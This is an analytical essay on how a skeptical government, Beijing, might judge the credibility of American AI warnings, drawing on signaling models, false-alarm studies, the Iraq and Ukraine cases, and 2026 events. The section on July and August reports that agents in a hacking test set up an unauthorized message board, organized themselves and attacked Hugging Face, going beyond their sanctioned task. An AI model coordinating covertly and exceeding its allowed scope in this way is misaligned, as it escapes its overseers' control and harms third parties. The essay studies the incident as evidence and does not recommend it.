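2. In the fourth term, a pretender is equally likely to please the board or to do as he likes. If the candidate pleases the board, its probability that he is reliable rises to 50%.
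3. In the fifth term, the board is then indifferent between the candidates and picks one at random. If it picks a pretender, he does as he likes.

The board can still expect a total of about 4.2 over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from the dull candidate. A receiver can likewise benefit from an enemy's accurate warnings while they last. But perfect conduct in the first three terms is no guide to conduct in the fifth. An AI company's accurate reports about minor flaws reveal little about whether it would exaggerate a danger when its whole commercial position was at stake. Its record is stronger evidence if it told the truth when it had much to gain from lying.

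In this example, a single act of disloyalty exposes the pretender, but a deceiver with imperfect information can blame a false report on bad luck. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to financial insiders and found that insiders can mislead investors repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Suppose an honest forecaster is wrong 20% of the time and a deceiver 50% of the time. One wrong forecast multiplies the odds that the source is a deceiver by only 2.5, and the next correct one cuts them by more than a third. Forecasts about AI are uncertain enough that a deceiver could easily pass off false warnings as honest mistakes.

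### Honest advisers who hold back

Honest people can also stay silent to protect their reputations. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) models an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but knows that some other advisers are biased toward one answer. If she gives that answer, she will look like one of them, and the decision maker will discount what she says later.

Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and an adviser's information is right 80% of the time. The receiver thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest and report what she sees, or to be biased and always warn.

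| First message and outcome | Chance that the adviser is honest | Danger, after her next warning |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, whatever happened | 100% | 80% |
| Warning, and the danger was real | 44% | 59% |
| Warning, and there was no danger | 17% | 53% |

A warning lowers trust in the adviser even if it proves right, as with the eager source described earlier. An honest adviser may therefore keep quiet about a modest danger so that people will listen when she warns of a larger one later. Morris shows that if she cares enough about her future influence, her advice conveys no information in equilibrium.

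In the same model, reputation also leads biased advisers to warn less often than they would like, and it helps the receiver learn who is biased. These benefits may be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice, depending on the model's parameters.

Whether a message looks suspicious depends on the audience. One of Morris's examples is a Cold War analyst who favored better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. A Chinese scientist who privately agrees with Amodei may stay silent for fear of sounding pro-American. An adviser in Washington who thinks Chinese laboratories take safety seriously may be just as reluctant to say so. Each government then hears less from the people whose agreement with the other side would be most informative.

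### Warnings of small risks

If a sender warns that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and it doesn't happen, the warning was not a false alarm, because it implied that the disaster would probably not happen. If a sender gives five independent warnings of this kind and the 10% estimate is accurate each time, there is a 59% chance that none of the five disasters will happen.

Suppose the sender puts the risk on each occasion at 10% and a skeptic puts it at 1%. A quiet outcome has a probability of 90% if the sender is right and 99% if the skeptic is right, a likelihood ratio of 0.91. Five quiet outcomes reduce the odds in favor of the sender's estimate to 0.91^5, or 62%, of their original value. If the two estimates were equally likely at the start, the sender's still has a probability of 38%.

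| Risk the sender gave | Odds multiplied by, after one quiet outcome | After five |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.00001 |

It would take 25 quiet outcomes to cut the odds for the 10% view to a tenth, but a single disaster would multiply those odds by 10.

The calculation treats the warnings as independent, but five warnings about successive AI models may all rest on one assumption, for instance that models of this kind learn to deceive their developers. In the extreme case, where either all five warnings come true or none do, five quiet outcomes provide only as much evidence as one.

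This makes small risks attractive to a sender that wants to raise alarms without having to answer for them. A warning that something "could" happen, with no probability or date, is even harder to refute. A receiver can ask for a probability and a date, then judge the sender on many forecasts together. If a sender has given 100 separate warnings, each with a probability of 10%, about 10 should have come true. AI companies have given far too few such forecasts for this test.

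### Warnings that prevent the event

Sometimes no disaster follows a warning because people took precautions. Suppose a real danger would lead to disaster 90% of the time without precautions and 9% of the time with them. If no disaster occurs, a receiver that initially thought the danger was 50% likely to be real should lower that estimate to 9% if everyone ignored the warning, but only to 48% if everyone took precautions.

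The millennium bug is the usual example. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on January 1, 2000. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been imaginary.

One way to tell these apart is to look at places that took fewer precautions. Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared less than the United States and also had few problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries depended less on old software and could use repairs that others had already made, so the test is imperfect.

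A warning can damage the warner's reputation even when it prevents the predicted harm. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said he would gladly accept criticism if the invasion he predicted did not happen. If Russia had not invaded, nobody outside the Kremlin could have known whether the American warnings had deterred it or had been wrong from the start.

### Do people stop listening?

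The evidence that false alarms make people ignore real ones is less clear than the common fear of this effect suggests. The fear is so widespread that Mackie (2013), in *Warning Fatigue*, a thesis on Australian bushfires, calls it "taken-for-granted".

*Cry Wolf* (1984) collects the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's laboratory studies of false alarms. He warned volunteers of an electric shock and then canceled it. When he threatened them again, they showed weaker physical signs of fear. In one experiment, the warning rose through three stages over three minutes, and volunteers could protect themselves at any time before the shock. Most who protected themselves did so as soon as the first stage began, so Breznitz added time pressure in the next experiment to separate the effect on fear from the effect on behavior. Volunteers had only the experimenter's word that a shock was coming, so a canceled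 threat was unusually informative.

PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) describes an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which 354 students played the role of a company that had to keep a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt them before a freeze cost $5,000. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20% ($1,000 ÷ $5,000). The same C ÷ L rule applies to restraint on AI.

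At the economically correct level of caution, the computer adviser recommended salt 45 times and was wrong 29 times (64%). A good adviser will often raise more false alarms than true ones when precautions are cheap. A more cautious adviser recommended salt 56 times and was wrong 38 times (68%). Its 11 extra warnings caught only two more freezes, so following them cost $11,000 and saved $10,000.

The press release says the students followed the more cautious adviser less often. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) are more guarded in their own summary of *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, reporting that very high and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions but that lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Giving the students the probability of a freeze improved their compliance and decisions. A probability lets the receiver see a warning that doesn't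 come true as one of the cases it should have expected, rather than as a broken promise.

Outside the laboratory, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, using a regression to hold other influences constant. In areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The study did not observe whether people ignored warnings, so some other difference between these areas could explain part of the result.

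Trainor and colleagues (2015) asked residents directly and found that they differed widely in what they counted as a false alarm. The actual rate in their county did not predict the rate they perceived, but it did predict how they responded to warnings, which is hard to explain if they didn't know the rate. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and people who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to shelter. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter had similarly found, after two hurricanes in 1996, that an unnecessary evacuation order did little to stop people in the Carolinas from leaving the next time.

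*Weathering Climate Change* describes a field experiment in which false alarms appeared to reduce farmers' trust in forecasts. Farmers who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds of a game played for money and offered less for a real forecasting service.

These studies suggest that false alarms do some damage, but much less than the proverb implies when the threat is familiar and taking shelter is easy. People in tornado country experience enough real tornadoes to stay attentive. Restraint on AI requires large sacrifices, and nobody has seen the catastrophe, so a false alarm about AI could do more harm. The remedy is probably similar. The UCL Warning Research Centre, in *False alarms and near misses* (2023), advises agencies that openness can reduce skepticism and increase trust in both the message and its source.

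### Iraq and Ukraine

The most damaging false alarm in recent American diplomacy concerned Iraq. In August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. In an October estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program, although the State Department's analysts disagreed with the nuclear claim. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons and at least 100 tons of chemical agent. Much of the evidence for the laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had lied.

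United Nations inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons in Iraq before the invasion in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country afterwards and found only old chemical shells. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about these weapons.

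The United States lost nearly 4,500 troops in Iraq and spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the war. The war alone does not prove that American leaders believed their claims about Iraqi weapons, since they had other reasons to want Saddam gone. The chemical protection suits that American troops wore as they crossed the border are better evidence, because they were hot, clumsy and useful only if Iraq had chemical weapons. Commanders evidently thought it did. They were wrong, and an observer who took their sincerity as proof of the weapons would have been wrong too.

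Nineteen years later, the United States gave a correct warning. From November 2021, American officials told allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. On February 18, 2022, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack, and the invasion began six days later. Many governments had doubted the warning. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

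Memories of Iraq did play a part. When the State Department accused Russia of planning a fake attack as a pretext, a reporter who asked for proof brought up Iraqi weapons. On February 17, Blinken acknowledged to the Security Council that some people were recalling earlier intelligence failures, and said he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one."

But Iraq was probably not the main reason for the disbelief. Britain had made the same mistake about Iraqi weapons, yet it gave the same warning about Russia, having seen much of the intelligence. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French analysts had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Moscow. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, worried that talk of war would cause panic and damage the economy. Everyone could see the Russian troops in commercial satellite photographs,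 so the disagreement was mostly about what Putin meant to do with them.

A single false alarm can greatly weaken the next warning without making it worthless. Suppose a receiver thinks there is an 80% chance that American intelligence has a false alarm rate of 10% and a 20% chance that the rate is 50%. Its average estimate of the rate is 18%. If the agencies detect 90% of real dangers, their warning has a likelihood ratio of 5. After one false alarm, the receiver should think the higher rate slightly more likely than the lower one. Its average estimate rises to 32%, and the likelihood ratio for the next warning falls to 2.8. That warning would raise a 10% prior to 24%, compared with 36% if there had been no false alarm.

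The United States also had different interests in the two warnings. In 2003, it wanted a war with Iraq and used the warning to justify it. In 2022, it warned that Russia would invade Ukraine within days and would have looked foolish if no invasion had come.

### The record of AI warnings

Warnings about AI have a shorter record. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, and held back the largest version because of concerns about malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

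OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model is unlikely to be what prevented a wave of abuse. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing, and no such wave followed. OpenAI had never confidently predicted one. It wrote that it was not sure the delay was the right decision and called it an experiment. Headlines turned this into a claim that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release," and many people now remember that claim as the false alarm.

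The table scores GPT-2 and five later warnings, up to Anthropic's restriction of its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

| Date | Warning | What followed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI: GPT-2 could help people mass-produce fake news and spam | Little sign of misuse, even after others copied it | Not borne out for GPT-2 |
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: AI could manipulate voters in the 2024 elections | Fakes circulated, but Meta traced under 1% of the election misinformation that its fact-checkers rated to AI | Not borne out |
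| May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with many researchers: AI poses a risk of extinction | The statement gave no probability or date | Undecided |
| July 2023 | Amodei: within two to three years, AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks | No known attack; companies tightened safeguards in 2025 | Undecided |
| January 2024 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre: AI would almost certainly increase cyberattacks within two years | Companies reported hackers using AI in real attacks | Borne out, by an unknown amount |
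| April 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability | An outside review found a leap in one skill but not clearly in another | Borne out in part |

It is still unclear whether Amodei's biological warning was right, because he was describing what AI would be able to do, and terrorists may not use that ability even if it exists. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make biological weapons. Failing to rule this out is much weaker than showing that the model would help, and the evidence came from the company that had given the warning.

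The hacking warnings have stronger support. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Beijing rejected the accusation, and outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for them to check. In the same month, Google described malicious software that queried AI models while running. Google competes with Anthropic, so its report adds some independent support.

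Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The trend implied that other models would reach the same level by about the end of 2026. The warning was therefore right about the ability to exploit flaws and only months early. If the repairs succeed, few attacks will follow and the warning may look exaggerated, as warnings about the millennium bug did.

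Six cases are too few to yield a false alarm rate, and someone else might have chosen a different six. Still, the two clear misses were about persuasion, and the two best results were about hacking. One possible reason is that developers can test whether a program breaks into a computer, while the effect of a fake article depends on how millions of readers react. A skeptic should then give more credit to a company's next warning about hacking than to its next one about propaganda. The record provides little evidence for or against warnings about loss of control.

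A state should discount a forecast's dates separately from its direction. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By that autumn, he said this was true of some teams at Anthropic, but it was not true of the industry. He was right about the direction but too early about the date, and a state should consider that when he gives another forecast in months.

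### Whose reputation is at stake?

A skeptic also has to decide whom to blame for a false alarm. OpenAI held back GPT-2, but Amodei was one of the researchers behind the model and left to help found Anthropic in 2021, so a skeptic could reasonably hold the episode against his judgment a little. It doesn't reflect on Google's engineers. Intelligence agencies and politicians, not AI companies, were responsible for the failure over Iraq.

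One company's false alarm should still make warnings from companies that share its staff, methods and beliefs somewhat less credible. The receiver in the earlier example thinks a source's false alarm rate is either 10% or 50%. If it also sees a 30% chance that two companies have the same rate for the same reasons, a false alarm from one lowers the likelihood ratio of that company's next warning from 5 to 2.8, and the other company's from 5 to about 4.

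A receiver that sees American companies as arms of the state would blame the United States for every company's false alarm. This weakens each company's reason to be honest, because the others can ruin the reputation that its honesty protects. Suppose a sender shares one reputation with nine others, each of which has a 10% chance of ruining it in any year. The reputation then has only a 39% chance of surviving the other nine for a year. In the formula for honesty, d falls from 0.9 to 0.35, and the largest temptation that the sender would resist falls from 9 to about 0.5.

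Beijing would therefore do better to keep a separate record for each company, agency and prominent individual, sorted by the kind of danger. When a warning is issued, it should also record what the sender claimed would happen, how probable they said it was and by what date. Otherwise, a cautious statement can later be misremembered as a false alarm, as happened with GPT-2, and a vague one can be counted as a correct prediction.

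## The American AI warnings of 2026, signal by signal

A state that kept a separate record for each American sender in 2026 would need at least three, for Anthropic, OpenAI and the Trump administration. Between June and November, the three together issued warnings, denials, an order and a pledge, and showed restraint once, and OpenAI had a serious accident.

The claim to test is that frontier AI will escape human control and cause a catastrophe if developers build it without limits. In this section, a likelihood ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 counts as near 1, one between 1.25 and 3 as modest, and one above 3 as large. These ratings and the probabilities behind them are judgments.

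### June: a call to slow down and an order to withdraw

On June 4, Anthropic warned in *When AI Builds Itself* that within two years AI systems might design and train their own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, with laboratories in several countries stopping together under verification, and said that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less. Three days before publishing this warning, Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out.

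This call's likelihood ratio is near 1. A frightened company would probably have made it, but a company that saw no danger could have made it too, since Anthropic promised to give up nothing unless its rivals did the same. Anthropic's evidence was that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems in May, and that engineers were adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. These figures could serve as a warning to regulators or an advertisement to investors, and outsiders could not check them. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Fudan cites, objected that they describe fast programming tools under human supervision, which are a long way from AI that improves itself.

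The timing that Fudan emphasizes is weak evidence of a commercial motive. Anthropic's listing took from June to November, so any warning in that period would have come close to some stage of the process. Fudan also notes that Anthropic released two powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, but a company that would stop only if everyone stopped would have released them whether or not its warnings were sincere.

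On June 10, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone who was not an American national, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. They returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

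A government that feared hacking tools in foreign hands would have issued this order, but a government that wanted to keep the best tools for Americans, or to punish a company it disliked, might have issued it too. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Commerce Department gave up little by issuing the order, while Anthropic and its customers lost the use of two models for almost three weeks. The order may be modest evidence that the models were good at hacking. For loss of control, its likelihood ratio is near 1, because a model could escape from an American user as easily as from a foreign one.

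Anthropic replied that Fable's safeguards were far more effective than those of any earlier model, and that other companies' models already had the ability that worried the government. These reassurances protected Anthropic's sales, so a skeptic should discount them too.

### Does Anthropic speak for America?

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Stan remarks that the ministry answered one executive's blog as if the American government had written it. The ministry had some grounds for this. Fudan notes that Claude was the first frontier model authorized for the American government's classified networks, and that Anthropic reportedly sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use Mythos. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that an AI company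 in this position becomes "strategic infrastructure".

The June order points the other way, because a state seldom withdraws the products of a company that acts for it. Suppose Beijing at first sees a 50% chance that Anthropic acts for Washington. It thinks there is a 5% chance that Washington would withdraw Anthropic's models if the company acted for it, and a 25% chance if the company were independent. After the order, the chance that Anthropic acts for Washington falls to 17%.

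This affects how Beijing should read Anthropic's next warning. An independent Anthropic might warn in 80% of dangerous cases and 50% of safe ones, while one that acted for the state would warn in 90% of cases either way. If Beijing keeps its original 50% estimate that Anthropic acts for the state, a warning is about 1.2 times as likely in a dangerous case as in a safe one. At 17%, it is about 1.4 times as likely. The order was poor evidence about AI, but it made the company's later statements slightly more believable.

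Anthropic's independence also makes its restraint less valuable to Beijing. If the company doesn't act for Washington, it can't make promises on Washington's behalf or stop OpenAI, Google or the Pentagon from carrying on, since only the government could bind them all. A skeptical state that distinguishes the company from the government should therefore treat Anthropic's warnings as stronger evidence of danger but weaker evidence that America will hold back.

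### July and August: the break-in at Hugging Face

On July 8, OpenAI began a very difficult hacking test called ExploitGym, in which tens of thousands of AI agents were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agent that created the board later handed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, which assigned jobs to the others, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Platformer reports that some agents volunteered to end their own runs early to benefit others.

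OpenAI's sincerity matters much less here than Anthropic's did in June, because the signal is a break-in rather than a statement by the company. The break-in also made OpenAI's own managers look negligent, so the company is unlikely to have invented it to cause a scare. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, the Los Angeles Times reported.

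Outsiders could also check a good deal of evidence. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

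OpenAI also published a technical report. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was disappointed that it mostly confirmed what people already knew. The outside report alarmed him far more, as *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows. A skeptic who read only OpenAI's account would have missed much of what made the incident alarming.

The investigation was limited because it focused on one week in July and relied on records that OpenAI supplied. All three investigators came from the safety community that METR shares with Anthropic, and no Chinese expert took part. In their favor, at least one of them had expected the findings to be less serious. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* describes how its author, having read that agents were "leaving notes" for each other, assumed this might be a garbled account of something innocent.

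OpenAI had told the agents to hack, so their hacking gives a skeptic little evidence about future AI. But nobody had told them to find one another, organize themselves and attack a real company. Mowshowitz points out that people who fear loss of control had predicted this kind of behavior. Suppose the probability of such an incident by the summer of 2026 was 60% if the claim about catastrophe is true. If the claim is false, 15% seems reasonable, because unruly behavior in today's agents may be a fault that better training will fix. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which is large.

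### September: an essay, a rebuttal and a pledge

In his September 12 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of agents might do. A skeptic who has read METR's report has already counted the second reason, and the first rests largely on what companies see in their own laboratories. A fresh warning from Anthropic might have had a likelihood ratio of 1.4 by then, but this one repeated so much that 1.2 is more reasonable.

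The request to keep advanced chips from China was not new. Nine months earlier, Chhabra (2025) had told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic would presumably have repeated the request in September even if the summer had been uneventful, so the request doesn't show that Amodei made up the danger to get the controls.

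Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Its rivals had not yet promised this, and by November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. The commitment comes closer to satisfying the separation condition, because evaluators are a greater threat to a company that is bluffing than to one that isn't. A bluffing company might still accept evaluators if it could choose friendly ones, and Amodei's example of an evaluator was METR. The commitment warrants a modest likelihood ratio of 1.5.

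Anthropic's competitors Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to the essay, as Karpf notes. Altman had earlier dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", but his change of tone isn't striking because he had nothing to lose by it. A coordinated slowdown would have suited his company, which had just lost control of its agents and was trying to catch up with Anthropic.

Trump answered the next day. He compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" whose scenarios would not happen, and he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in Global Times. A president who has staked his reputation on American dominance in AI would say this in almost any circumstances. If the probability that he would say it is 95% when there is no danger and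 85% when there is, the likelihood ratio is about 0.9. His remarks are better evidence that Washington would not slow down than that AI is safe. Even so, the White House soon agreed with Beijing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would have little purpose if Trump's officials were sure there would be none.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it created no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump also backed the rapid expansion of data centers and planned a ten-person board to oversee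 AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The accord is an example of pooling, because companies that feared AI and companies that did not could sign it with equal ease. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Signing is therefore no evidence of what a company believes, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

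Two statements to investors came out in the same week. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies selling shares have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, since investors may sue over any they omit, so this warning adds almost no evidence of danger. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could have been expensive, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

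### November: a six-week delay

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. He also announced an experiment in which Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make later models more capable.

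Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. It considers the waiting period more important, because keeping to 14 days throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

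These estimates imply very different signal strengths. A bluffer might hope that Beijing will respond by holding back Chinese laboratories for 60 days. If the bluffer loses 3 days of progress to its own delay, it gains on average when it puts the chance of that response above 5%. If it loses six weeks, the chance has to exceed 70%. The true loss probably lies in between, because a model that arrives six weeks late can lose sales even if the company's research hardly slows.

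Outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had delayed anything. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it. The evaluators inside Anthropic could settle the question by publishing what they saw.

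Anthropic's record of making sacrifices is mixed. Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses by it, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. The company's biggest sacrifice of 2026 was probably refusing the military's demands in February, which it said could reduce its revenue for the year by billions of dollars. The refusal is evidence that its leaders will risk revenue for a principle, but that principle concerned weapons and surveillance, not AI that escapes control.

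The delay and the waiting period together warrant a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. They are better evidence than another essay would have been, but a bluffer could also have been willing to accept them.

### Would a full pause be a better signal?

Lifland's group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to "signal seriousness to China". American negotiators would then try very hard to get an international agreement to slow down. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

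Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The pause is a far stronger signal than anything Anthropic did. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a three-month national pause would use up at least a quarter of it. A government that cared only about dominance would accept this loss only if it expected a larger Chinese delay. If it hoped for a six-month delay, it would need to think China was at least 50% likely to agree, and nothing in Beijing's public statements justified such confidence. A government that feared a catastrophe could accept worse odds,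 because it would also count the harm the pause might prevent.

Lifland is right that a pause would be hard to fake, but Beijing would learn little about American plans from a pause by Anthropic alone. Only the US government could order a national pause. It did not share the fear that a pause would express, and Trump had ruled one out.

It is also unclear how Beijing would interpret a pause. The American ban on CFC sprays had very little effect on European policy, and the Chinese commentators who attributed a call to slow down to commercial motives might attribute a pause to a technical setback. Lifland's fallback plan, to resume if talks fail, would give them another reason for doubt.

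Anthropic could sincerely believe its warnings and still carry on. A commenter on LessWrong illustrated this with rough figures. A developer might see an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI itself, and a 60% chance if its rivals do. By its own estimate, stopping alone would make things worse, even though it sees a one-in-five chance of disaster if it continues. The weakness of this reasoning is that every company in the race can believe it is the careful one. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

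Amodei's first reason also makes his smaller steps weaker signals to China. He told Beijing, in effect, that American restraint would not go far enough to let China catch up. A Chinese official could then see the six-week delay as only as much caution as Anthropic could exercise without losing its place.

### How Beijing answered

Most of the Chinese response to Amodei's September essay concerned his proposals. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. A Global Times editorial, quoted by ABC News, called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University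 pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

These objections are sound, but they are not evidence about whether AI agents can escape human control. Amodei did ask for cooperation and containment at the same time, Anthropic would profit from both, and Beijing had good reason to refuse his terms.

Fudan's analysis examines the evidence in more detail. Besides Marcus's objection, it cites the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who argued that physical limits constrain recursive self-improvement and that current language models lack the understanding of the physical world they would need for it. It also makes the fair point that a slowdown is hard to verify, since a company can announce one and continue in private. Its remark that Amodei never signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause is less persuasive. Amodei wrote in September that a pause made little sense in 2023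 because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. This explanation is convenient for him, but it fits the facts as well as Fudan's suspicion does. Fudan published its analysis in June, before the Hugging Face attack, so it could not consider the year's strongest evidence.

Other Chinese skeptics accept that AI might misbehave but trust the state to stop it. Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). A government with that much control over its networks can reasonably assign a lower probability to its defenses failing. But it would still have to notice the problem in time, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted several days.

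Chinese institutions also expressed their own fears about AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on September 13, the day after Amodei's. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that the essay's main concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability, followed by cyberthreats, and that it did not mention human extinction. The Global Times article that reported Trump's remarks also said that declaring a winner would clearly not make shared AI risks any less real.

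*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), a November essay in the Chinese Communist Party journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

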